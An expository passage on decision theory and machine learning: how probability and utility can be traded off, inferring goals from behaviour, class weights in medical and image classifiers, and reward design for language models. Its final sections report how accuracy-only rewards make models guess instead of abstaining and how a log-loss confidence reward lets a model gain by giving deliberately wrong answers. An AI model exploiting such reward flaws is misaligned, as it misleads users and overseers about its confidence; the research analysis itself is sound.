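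for any positive a and any c that keeps 1 + c·U(A) positive for every proposition. The ranking of propositions stays exactly the same. Here are two accounts of one farmer, with c = 1/2 and a = 1.

| Weather | Probability, first account | Utility, first account | Probability, second account | Utility, second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 1/6 | 3 | 5/12 | 1.2 |
| Light rain | 1/6 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
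| Dry | 2/3 | −1 | 1/3 | −2 |

In one account, the farmer thinks rain is unlikely and would be delighted by it; in the other, the farmer expects rain and dreads a drought. Both accounts give the farmer the same preferences. For example, "heavy rain or dry" has a utility of −0.20 in one and −0.22 in the other, which puts it between "light rain" and "dry" in both. The preferences match because probability times utility is the same for each kind of weather in both accounts. A proposition with utility U in one account then has utility U/(1 + cU) in the other, which rises with U, so the order can't change.

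If every more detailed description of the weather has a utility between −1 and 3, then c can be anything between −1/3 and 1, and the farmer's probability of rain can be anything between 1/9 and 1. *Probability is Real and Value is Complex*, a forum discussion of the result, calls this freedom "wiggle room" between probability and preference.

The freedom is narrower than with state-dependent utility. The weights must be a linear function of desirability, so a single number c fixes them all. Two outcomes that the farmer likes equally keep the same relative probability, and a proposition that she finds neither better nor worse than average has a factor of 1. If she doesn't care whether a certain coin lands heads, her probability for heads cannot change. Her preferences can also show which of two such neutral propositions she considers more likely. Suppose A and B are neutral, C is a disaster,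 and no two of them can happen together. The news "A or C" is less alarming the more probable A is, so she prefers it to "B or C" exactly when she thinks A is more probable than B. Broome similarly explains the theory's *impartiality* axiom as requiring that such comparisons give the same answer whichever C is used.

This matters for LawZero's aim of building a system without preferences. Such a system would be neutral about everything, so every factor would be 1, but it would have no disaster C to compare things with. An observer therefore couldn't infer its beliefs from its choices, and would have to take its stated probabilities at face value or check them in some other way.

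Even in Jeffrey's theory, some agents' preferences determine unique probabilities. This happens when utility is unbounded both above and below, because only c = 0 then keeps every factor positive. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* describes the same division geometrically. The positive measures that an agent's preferences allow form a cone with either one or two dimensions, and the probability is unique only if there is one. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions another way to restore uniqueness, which is to supplement the agent's preferences with separate judgments about which propositions are more probable.

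### Inferring a goal from behaviour

So far, the agent has at least chosen well by her own standards. The problem is harder for an observer who doesn't know this. LawZero's example of a goal is a chess engine's preference for winning over losing, but an engine that wins every game could in principle want to lose and be very bad at losing.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this argument precise in 2018, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. Any behaviour could come from a perfect maximiser rewarded for exactly those acts, a perfect minimiser punished for them, or a planner that ignores rewards and always acts that way. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these accounts are about as short to write down as any that fit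 the behaviour, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favour a more sensible one. A realistic account of a human, who wants certain things and pursues them with characteristic mistakes, is probably more complicated than all three.

Levine draws the corresponding conclusion about beliefs, that behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world without further assumptions. A doctor might order a biopsy because she thinks a tumour is likely or because she dreads missing one. If the doctor might also be careless, an observer learns even less from the order.

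### Rewards and goals written as probabilities

Machine learning has its own version of the flood forecaster. Developers often train a language model with rewards while penalising it for moving away from the model they started with. Let p₀(y|x) be the starting model's probability of output y given prompt x, r(x, y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The developers look for the distribution p that maximises

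E_p[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Define a tilted distribution

p*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it into the objective gives β ln Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p*). Only the last term depends on p, and by Gibbs' inequality it is best when p = p*. Multiplying an output's probability by a weight w before rescaling is therefore the same as giving it a reward of β ln w, and doubling its weight is the same as a reward of β ln 2.

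Suppose a model writes "tumour" in 20 percent of its reports on a certain kind of scan. With β = 0.1, a reward of 0.07 each time it writes the word raises the ideal share to 33 percent. The developers give this reward whether or not the patient has a tumour. A class weight applies only to scans that do show one, but the resulting probabilities are identical. A Bayesian would also move from 0.20 to 0.33 after seeing a blood test result that is twice as common in patients with tumours as in those without. *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this correspondence, treating the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

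Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, goes further and writes the goal as a probability distribution. In Levine's presentation, a goal distribution g gives high probability to the observations an agent would like to receive, and the agent chooses actions that make the average of −log g(x) low. His example is a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is then very "surprising", so the creature puts on a coat. This is expected-utility maximisation with a utility of log g(x). If g gives 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold, the utility of being warm is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Any bounded utility over observations can be written in this form, up to a constant.

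In the full theory, the agent also gets a reward for observations that carry information about the hidden state of the world. Levine gives this reward and the separate goal distribution as the standard answers to an old objection that an agent trying only to make its own forecasts come true would seek out the most predictable place available, such as a dark, quiet room. So although beliefs and goals are both probability distributions in this theory, the agent needs a separate distribution for each.

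Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) come closer to merging probability and utility in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They model a network as a group of smaller agents, each of which is a probability distribution P whose utility for an outcome is log P. They choose this utility because developers train nearly all modern networks to maximise log-probability. If they are right, LawZero's unweighted predictor already prefers whatever is common in its training text. A model that gives "lift" a probability of 0.8 and "elevator" 0.2 would prefer "lift" by ln 4.

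The trouble with this reading is that prediction and goal-seeking both minimise an average of −log P, but they do so by changing different parts of it. In training, the data determine which outcomes enter the average, and the network can adjust only P. If the text uses "lift" 80 percent of the time and "elevator" 20 percent, the best P for "lift" is 0.8. An agent with a goal holds P fixed and changes which outcomes occur. If its goal distribution has the same 80 and 20 percent split, its best plan is to say "lift" every time, for an average utility of −0.22, compared with −0.50 if it says "lift" 80 percent of the time. A predictor that gave "elevator" no probability would have an infinite loss the first time the word appeared. Training can therefore maximise log-probability without the trained network treating it as a utility over outcomes.

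But this difference isn't always visible in the outputs. If the agent also gets a reward for variety equal to the entropy of its outputs, its best plan is to say "lift" 80 percent of the time after all. To tell a goal from a forecast, an observer would have to see what happens when it doesn't match the world. For example, if the creature's temperature drops to 35°C, the number 37 was a forecast if the creature revises it, and a goal if the creature reaches for a coat.

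### Evidence that can break the tie

The sceptical results all concern an observer who knows only choices or reports, but usually somebody knows more. Suppose the river floods in 20 percent of the years for which the flood forecaster reported 0.33. This doesn't by itself show that she has a stake, since she might be honest and mistaken. But if she sees the outcomes and has no stake, her report should move towards 0.20 as the years pass, while a forecaster with k = 2 will stay at 0.33 indefinitely. If her report hasn't moved after many years, one could still insist that she believes every future year will differ from the past ones, but that is much less plausible than that she is worried about money.

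Another approach is to measure the stake. Anyone who knows that k is 2 can recover the forecaster's belief of 0.20 from her report, just as with a known class weight. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) observe in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* that the theoretical literature on elicitation stresses the need for strong extra assumptions or "calibrating adjustments" of this kind. We could learn how curved the forecaster's utility for money is from her gambles on dice, and how much poorer a flood would make her from her bank statements. But these give k only if a flood doesn't change what a dollar is worth to her in any other way, and her choices can't establish that.

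An experimenter can do better by controlling the probability. Suppose a fair coin, instead of the river, decides whether the forecaster loses $50,000, and she has to forecast the loss under a proper score. With k = 2 she reports 2/3. Nobody would take this for her opinion of a fair coin, so it exposes the stake directly. (An ethics committee might prefer smaller sums.)

Controlling the probability can also reveal an agent's beliefs when its utility is known. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which of them works. An experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α and raises α until the agent switches. Suppose the agent believes that treatment A cures a share a of patients when the variable is 1 and treatment B cures a share b when it is 0, and that it values all cures equally. The agent switches when αa = (1 − α)b. If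 it switches at α = 0.4, it must consider A to be 1.5 times as effective as B. But if it might care 1.5 times as much about the patients whom A can help, the same switch is consistent with it considering the treatments equally effective, so the experimenter must know the utility to infer the beliefs.

Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt that turns this trick into a general method. If an agent performs almost as well as possible under a large enough family of interventions, an observer who knows its utility can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects that utility. If the agent performs perfectly, the reconstruction is exact for almost all the decision problems they consider. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environmental variables that affect its score, and it doesn't establish whether the agent represents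 the model internally in any recognisable form. In later work with Abel, they avoid having to infer a goal by studying agents that can pursue many different goals. An observer can then use the agent's policy to estimate the probabilities with which its actions change the world, and for goals made of n successive steps the error in each estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A change in the base rate does not always separate probability from utility. If floods become more common and the forecaster learns that their odds have doubled, her reported odds rise from 1:2 to 1:1, but so do those of her neighbour with no stake, and they still agree. The change does separate the two engineers who doubled the weight on tumours, one because she expected more of them and the other because she dreaded missing one. Once tumours have become more common and the training data reflect this, the first engineer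 has no reason to keep the extra weight, while the second has as much reason as before. Whether each engineer then removes it from the code is evidence of why she added it.

The best evidence about a trained model is the training code, which most of the sceptical arguments leave out. A developer who can read the class weight there doesn't need to infer it from behaviour. Similarly, if training reached the ideal distribution, anyone who has both the rewarded language model and the model it started from can calculate the reward for each output as β ln(p*/p₀), up to a constant for each prompt. Someone who has only the rewarded model can't do this, because any starting model that gives nonzero probability to the same outputs would fit, given a suitable reward. LawZero's distinction therefore still holds as a claim about how a model was trained, even if nobody can recover it from the model's answers.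 But the code doesn't show whether a network trained with double weight on tumours computes 0.20 internally and then inflates it to 0.33, or learns only the 0.33.

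## Whether weighting changes what a network learns or only what it reports

If a class weight changes only what a classifier reports, dividing its predicted odds by the weight should give the same probabilities as training without the weight. This is true for the ideal minimiser. For trained models, it depends largely on how closely they can fit their training data. Simple medical risk models behave almost as the theory predicts, but in large neural networks the weight's effect may fade during training, or the network may learn less than it would have without the weight.

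### Risk models that mostly change their reports

When a disease is rare, medical researchers often balance their training data by duplicating sick patients, discarding healthy ones or generating synthetic sick ones. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) examines how this affects forecasts, using logistic regression to predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The study did not test class weights directly, but duplicating sick patients at random is a noisy way of giving them more weight.

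Their main measure was the *calibration intercept*, the amount that must be added to a model's log-odds to make its forecasts right on average. It is negative if the forecasts are too high. If balancing multiplies the odds by k and does nothing else, the intercept should be −ln k. In the training data, 19.2 percent of the tumours were malignant, so balancing should multiply the odds by 0.808/0.192, or 4.2, and give an intercept of −1.44. The intercepts were between −1.32 and −1.50 for the balanced models and about 0.05 for the unbalanced ones.

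The same calculation fits their simulations, which covered 24 scenarios with 2,000 runs each.

| Share of patients with the disease | Intercept if balancing only multiplies the odds | Median intercepts after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Multiplying all the odds by the same number doesn't change the order in which a model ranks patients. On the ovarian data, every model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 or 0.80, so balancing left the ranking about as good as before. At a cut-off of 50 percent, however, the unbalanced model detected 31 percent of the cancers and correctly classified 96 percent of the benign tumours, while the balanced models detected about 70 percent of the cancers and correctly classified about 75 percent of the benign tumours. Lowering the unbalanced model's cut-off to 19.2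 percent had much the same effect as balancing.

The preference that balancing introduced into these models is little more than a constant added to the log-odds. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues re-estimated that constant on the original data in their simulations, the median intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03 in all but one scenario. Leaving the constant in can do harm. A doctor who used the balanced models to refer every patient with a forecast above 30 percent would have done worse than by referring nobody, with needless referrals weighted as that cut-off implies.

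Balancing also caused some errors that a constant can't correct. Discarding healthy patients left less data to learn from, and in the ovarian study it made the ordinary regression's forecasts too extreme. The exception in the simulations was a severe case of the same problem. With 2,500 patients, a 1 percent disease rate and 24 predictors, discarding left about 25 sick and 25 healthy patients. The regression could then often separate the two groups perfectly, so its coefficients kept growing instead of converging.

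Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with models that included neural networks and boosted trees. They changed only the class mix in the training data. The area under the ROC curve fell by 0.002 when they duplicated patients, 0.004 when they discarded patients (a difference that could be chance) and 0.01 when they added synthetic patients. Brier scores rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. Inflated forecasts alone would raise Brier scores, so the rise doesn't show that the models had learned less. If a patient has a 10 percent risk, a forecast of 10 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and a forecast of 50 percent has one of 0.25. The area under the curve, which hardly changed, is better evidence of what the models had learned.

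SMOTE creates the synthetic patients by placing each new case partway between a real sick patient and one of that patient's nearest sick neighbours. This changes what the sick class looks like as well as how common it is, so a class weight doesn't fully describe it. Many SMOTE variants are even less like a class weight, because they favour some members of the rare class over others as starting points. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) counts 24 such methods among the 37 variants it surveys. Andersen and colleagues also cite simulations by Carriero and others, across several machine-learning algorithms, in which standard recalibration could not fully correct the damage from balancing. For flexible models, then, undoing a weight's effect may take more than subtracting a constant.

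### Weights that wear off

Class weights matter when a model cannot fit every training example, because they determine which errors it makes. A large neural network can often fit every example, which leaves no training errors to trade off.

Let m be the log-odds that a network gives to the correct class of some example. Once m is large, the log loss on that example is close to e^(−m). A weight of w turns this into

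w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so the weighted example counts as though its log-odds were lower by ln w. For a weight of 256, that is 5.5. Early in training this is a big difference. But log loss never quite reaches zero, so a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by making all its log-odds larger. The 5.5 stays fixed while the log-odds grow, and it matters less and less to where the network draws the line between the classes. For linear models on separable data, Soudry and colleagues had proved that this line converges to the one with the widest gap on either side, which doesn't depend on the weights.

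Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary networks behave the same way. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. At first the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights. On average, 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78 percent of networks that had the same weight but different random starting points. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first comes from majority votes over nine networks, which removes some noise. Still, they suggest that the weights had little effect by the end of training.

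One objection is that even the ideal weighted output would hardly change for a clear photograph of a cat, because the photograph almost certainly shows a cat. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5 percent of the training labels in each class. A cat photograph then had a 5 percent chance of being labeled "dog", or odds of 1 to 19, so with any weight above 19 on dogs the ideal classifier would call every image a dog. The trained networks did not do this. They had fitted the flipped labels too, and the weights again made little difference.

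This result is a problem for LawZero's inference from the loss to the classifier. A network trained with a heavy weight on dogs may label images just as an unweighted one does, so if the weight expresses a preference, it doesn't appear in the network's decisions. The result is equally a problem for reading the weight as a belief that the population has more dogs, since that belief would also lead the network to label more images "dog". However, the experiment measured only the labels, and the networks' probabilities might still have differed.

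The length of training therefore matters as much as the formula. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Engineers usually stop after three or four, when the weighting still has an effect. Weighting should also keep its effect in models trained on so much data that they never fit all of it perfectly.

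L2 regularisation restored part of the class weights' effect, probably because penalising large parameters stops the log-odds from growing indefinitely. An engineer who increases the L2 penalty to prevent overfitting may therefore also strengthen a class weight's effect without meaning to. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training but doesn't penalise large parameters, did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, preserved some of it, for reasons that remain unclear.

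Deleting images of one class changed the networks' predictions, and weighting the remaining images to compensate didn't restore the balance. Under Elkan's rule, deletion and weighting have the same effect on the ideal minimiser. Byrd and Lipton suggest that networks which fit all their data may respond to where the training examples lie but not to how densely they are packed. That would explain the difference, because deletion removes some of the locations while weighting changes only the density.

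Later work has mostly supported these findings. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain formally why the effect fades, based on the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach, and analyse how weights affect performance on new data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small re-test, again found that the weights mattered early in training and in combination with L2 regularisation, but not with dropout. It found no visible benefit from weighting on an imbalanced image dataset. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a replacement for weighting called importance tempering, which is meant to improve the boundary between classes in very large networks.

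### Networks that learn less under a weight

In *Misaligned by Design*, the economists David Autor, Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx studied networks in which the weights still had an effect. They trained a 121-layer network on about 91,000 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none, and a vision transformer on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each experiment they favoured one class by 99 to 1.

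They compared two procedures. In *weighted training*, they trained the network with the 99-to-1 loss. In *ex post weighting*, they trained it with plain log loss and then applied the class-weight formula to its outputs. They judged both procedures on test images by the 99-to-1 loss, which only the first network had trained on. They also computed a "classification utility", which gives credit for each correct label, with 99 times as much for the favoured class. The table shows the best result from each run, averaged over five runs. Lower losses and higher utilities are better.

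| Favoured class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
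| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had the lower loss every time. Except for infiltration, even its worst run had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. Its loss was also lower, at 0.696 compared with 0.723, when the economists weighted each disease by the inverse of its frequency. The differences in utility were smaller, as they expected, because a modest change in a probability often doesn't change the chosen label.

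The weight did change the reports in the intended direction. Before any adjustment, the weighted network's pneumonia forecasts had a lower weighted loss than the plain network's. The plain network had the lower loss only after its forecasts were adjusted. Because the adjustment adds no information about the X-rays, the weighted network must have learned less that was useful for this loss, or used what it had learned less well.

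Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two effects of a loss. It determines which report is best for a given belief, and how much the network gains by improving that belief. A heavy weight gets the best report right but can reduce the gain from improving the belief. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a network could learn to separate a group at 30 percent risk from an equally large group at 70 percent. Under plain log loss, learning to separate them reduces the average loss by 0.082. With a 99-to-1 weight, the best outputs for the two groups are 97.7 and 99.6 percent, compared with 99 percent for everyone if the network can't tell the groups apart. Since these outputs hardly differ, the network gains little by learning which group a patient belongs to. If the two weights average 1, the loss falls by only 0.0034, about a twenty-fifth as much as under plain log loss.

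Although weighting reduces the gain in some places, the loss with these weights rewards distinctions between risks below 1 percent up to twice as strongly as plain log loss does. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might therefore work better in some settings where the first steps of learning are very easy. They argue that raising both weights together wouldn't solve the problem in practice, because engineers would have to lower the learning rate to compensate. In their experiments, they scaled the weights so that a forecaster who knew only the base rates would have the same loss under both procedures.

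A simpler explanation is that heavy weights make learning noisier. Only 0.3 percent of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, and each of these carried 99 times the weight of any other image. A weighted average of such data is about as noisy as a plain average over 5.5 percent as many images. Autor and colleagues reject a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are simply more efficient, partly because the plain network should then win even without the adjustment. But the unadjusted outputs aren't designed to minimize the weighted loss, so they would probably lose under either explanation. The results don't show whether noise or a weaker reward for learning is responsible, and both may contribute.

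Either way, the findings fit poorly with the idea that the weight gives the network a preference for catching pneumonia. A doctor who was afraid of missing a case would have reason to study the X-rays more closely, but the weighted network made worse forecasts by the very standard meant to reflect that fear. The size of the effect also matters for LawZero's example, which doubles a weight in a two-class classifier. Doubling is far milder than a weighting of 99 to 1, and earlier work by three of the economists found only small effects in a yes-or-no pneumonia detector.

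### When weights shrink the spread of beliefs

Gans turns the economists' explanation into a theorem about yes-or-no outcomes. He describes what a classifier has learned by the distribution of its beliefs, Q, after undoing any known distortion in its outputs. A classifier that has learned nothing gives every patient the base rate, while a well-informed one has beliefs spread out towards 0 and 1. Gans assumes that training chooses the distribution that minimises

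E[H(Q)] + C(Q)

where H is the Bayes risk and C is the cost of learning, which stands for limited data, limited capacity, regularisation and similar obstacles. Let Q₀ be the choice under plain loss, with Bayes risk H, and Q₁ the choice under weighted loss, with Bayes risk H_w. Each is at least as good as the other by its own standard:

E[H(Q₀)] + C(Q₀) ≤ E[H(Q₁)] + C(Q₁)

E[H_w(Q₁)] + C(Q₁) ≤ E[H_w(Q₀)] + C(Q₀)

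When you add the two lines, the learning costs cancel. Writing D for H_w − H, what remains is

E[D(Q₁)] ≤ E[D(Q₀)]

If D is strictly convex, its average rises when beliefs spread out around the same mean, so Q₁ can't be a more spread-out version of Q₀. If one is a blurred version of the other, the blurred one must be Q₁, the result of weighted training.

Blurring beliefs can hurt a user who chooses well and never helps her. Suppose a missed tumour does 2 units of harm and a needless biopsy does 1, so the threshold for ordering a biopsy is a belief of 1/3. Plain training produces a belief of 0.05 for half the patients and 0.35 for the other half. The doctor orders biopsies for the second half, and the average harm is 0.375 per patient. If weighting pulls the beliefs in to 0.10 and 0.30, she orders no biopsies and the average harm rises to 0.40. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help her, because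 at a belief of 0.30 a biopsy does more expected harm than it prevents. Gans proves that plain training is at least as good for every expected-utility decision about the outcome, whatever the utilities, and concludes that preferences belong in the decision rule.

The theorem depends heavily on the absolute size of the weights. Let w₁ be the weight on tumours and w₀ the weight on healthy scans. The weighted Bayes risk bends more or less sharply than the plain one by a factor of

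w₁w₀ / (w₀ + q(w₁ − w₀))

This factor is w₁ at q = 0 and w₀ at q = 1, and lies between them elsewhere. D is convex only if the factor never exceeds 1, which requires both weights to be at most 1.

LawZero's doubled weight does not meet this condition. With weights of 2 and 1, the factor is 2/(1 + q), which is above 1 for every belief q below 1. The argument then implies the opposite result, that the doubled weight should make the classifier learn *more*. If the engineer instead halves the weight on healthy scans, the factor is 1/(1 + q) and the classifier should learn less, although the ideal output is the same in both cases. With weights of 4/3 and 2/3, which average 1, the factor is above 1 for beliefs below 1/3 and below 1 for higher beliefs, so no prediction follows from the theorem.

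The scale of the weights matters because doubling both has the same effect as halving the cost of learning, even though it doesn't alter the trade-off between a missed tumour and a needless biopsy. So even where a weight changes what a classifier learns, the direction of the change needn't follow from the preference the weight is supposed to express.

Like the comparison of log loss with the Brier score, the theorem assumes that one set of beliefs is a blurred version of the other. Gans calls this a substantive restriction, though a reasonable one if training mainly varies in one respect, such as its length. He suggests testing it by calibrating both networks' outputs and comparing how far, on average, they exceed each possible cut-off, counting the excess as zero for outputs below it. If the plain network has the higher average at some cut-offs and the weighted network at others, neither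 set of beliefs is a blurred version of the other.

### When users cannot apply a threshold

If training ignores which errors are worse, someone has to account for that correctly afterward. Gans cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode its confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. Radiologists and the AI did so badly together that Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases to one or the other alone.

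Gans models the difficulty as an attention penalty that rises with the amount of information in a forecast. Suppose the plain classifier's forecasts would prevent 10 units of harm and contain 0.3 units of information, while the weighted classifier's would prevent 8 and contain 0.2. If the doctor's penalty is 25 per unit of information, the plain forecasts are worth 10 − 7.5, or 2.5, and the weighted ones are worth 8 − 5, or 3. The weighted classifier is better for her because its forecasts contain less information. The two are equally good at a penalty of 20 per unit, which is the difference in harm prevented divided by the difference in information. If the penalty is high enough, she would do best to ignore both.

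This reversal holds only if the doctor can't easily simplify the forecasts. If the hospital can turn the plain classifier's probabilities into "biopsy" or "no biopsy" before she sees them, she gets the benefit of the extra knowledge without the effort. Gans acknowledges that an easier display may serve her as well as weighted training. The case for weighting the loss then rests on the limits of the people using the classifier, and is not evidence about the classifier's preferences.

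### The same choice in language models

Gans extends the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model learns from people's comparisons of outputs to give each output a score r, which is the training reward. The ideal result is again the starting distribution tilted by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. A class weight tilts the reported probability of an outcome whose actual probability doesn't depend on the report, whereas here the tilt changes which outputs the model produces.

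If the score measures quality accurately and users keep wanting the same thing, the tilt helps. Gans proves that it raises, or at least never lowers, the chance that an output exceeds any given level of quality. The claim that weighting blurs beliefs has no counterpart here, because the tilt is meant to change the average output.

Training on one set of weights can hurt users who want something different. Suppose a model can give a helpful answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for caution, or a careful one that scores 0.5 and 0.9. Developers who put 70 percent of the weight on helpfulness and the rest on caution would value the helpful answer at 0.72 and the careful one at 0.62. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.02, training makes the helpful one about 148 times as likely as the other. A later user who puts 70 percent of the weight on caution would value the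 helpful answer at 0.48 and the careful one at 0.78. She gets about 0.48 on average from the trained model, but she could get 0.78 by choosing between the starting model's two answers. Gans calls such a loss a "capability tax". A larger β reduces it because the model keeps more of its original variety.

Strong training also magnifies mistakes in the score. Suppose the score is half true quality and half a feature that people reward by mistake, such as a confident tone. A good but hesitant answer has a quality of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.2, so it scores 0.55. A worse but confident one has a quality of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.8, so it scores 0.70. If the two start out equally likely, the average quality is 0.75. Training lowers that average to 0.74 with β at 1 and to 0.61 with β at 0.05.

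Choosing afterwards requires a way to score the candidate answers for each user, and a starting model that produces a good answer often enough to find one in a reasonable number of attempts. Gans accepts that building the preference into the model may work better when only a few attempts are practical.

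## Whether reinforcement learning leaves language models with usable probabilities

LawZero's researchers accept that reinforcement learning can easily give a language model goals. If it does, the change may show in the model's probabilities, and an observer can look for it in three places. The first is how often the model gives each answer when asked the same question many times. This depends on its *token probabilities*, the probabilities it gives to each possible next word or word-fragment. The second is the confidence the model states, such as "80 percent sure". The third is whether it answers or says "I don't know". These three would agree in a careful person but often don't in a language model, so a result about one may not hold for the others.

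### Why rewarding right answers makes guessing pay

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for maths or factual questions, the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If its best answer has a chance p of being right, answering scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for all grading of this kind and compares the models to students in an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, only one gave any credit for admitting ignorance. Developers use benchmarks to choose between models, so this grading can favour models that guess even if nobody uses it as a training reward.

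The same reward removes information from the token probabilities. Suppose a model believes that a treaty dates from 1713 with probability 0.6 and from 1714 with probability 0.4. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it is right 52 percent of the time. If it always says 1713, it is right 60 percent of the time. The reward, like absolute error, therefore favours always giving the more likely answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising expected reward can in practice leave a model with most of its probability on a single output.

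A penalty for moving away from the starting model softens the effect, because the ideal result is then the starting distribution tilted toward replies with higher reward. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the share of replies giving 1713 rises from 60 to 92 percent instead of to 100. The model's belief in effect counts twice, once in the starting distribution and once in the average reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) says that a calibrated reward makes such a tilt a Bayesian update, but that description fits better when the reward brings new evidence than when it repeats what the model already believed.

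Penalising errors gives the model a reason to abstain. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the developer therefore sets

L = t/(1 − t)

This gives a penalty of 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60 percent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80 percent sure would gain 0.2.

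The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose including the scoring in each question. Each penalty sets a confidence threshold for answering, so if a model responded ideally across a range of penalties, its responses would reveal its confidence almost exactly.

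They tried this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A simple remedy was to generate two answers and abstain if they disagreed. When the questions didn't mention the scoring, this raised GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it because accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent.

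### Adding a score for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to give both an answer and a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, because the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 70 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.49 on average and one with a 40 percent chance earns 0.16, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and state that probability as its confidence.

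Log loss works differently. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − H(p), where p is the probability that its answer is right and H is the entropy in nats. An answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while an answer that is certainly wrong, reported with zero confidence, gets 0. The model therefore does better to give a certainly wrong answer unless it has one with at least about a 65 percent chance of being right.

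This happens because the model chooses its answer, and so also chooses the event whose probability it reports. A proper score elicits an honest report about any event, but its expected value is best when the outcome is certain, and the outcome of a deliberate mistake is as certain as that of a sure success. Multiplying the reward for right answers by 5 only reduces the problem, since a certainly wrong answer still scores higher than one with a 1 percent chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that, for any bounded proper score, some finite weight on correctness is enough to remove it. For the Brier score the weight must be at least 1, which is the weight they use. With a weight of 0.5, the expected reward is p² − 0.5p, so a deliberate mistake has a higher expected reward than any answer with a nonzero chance of being right below 50 percent.

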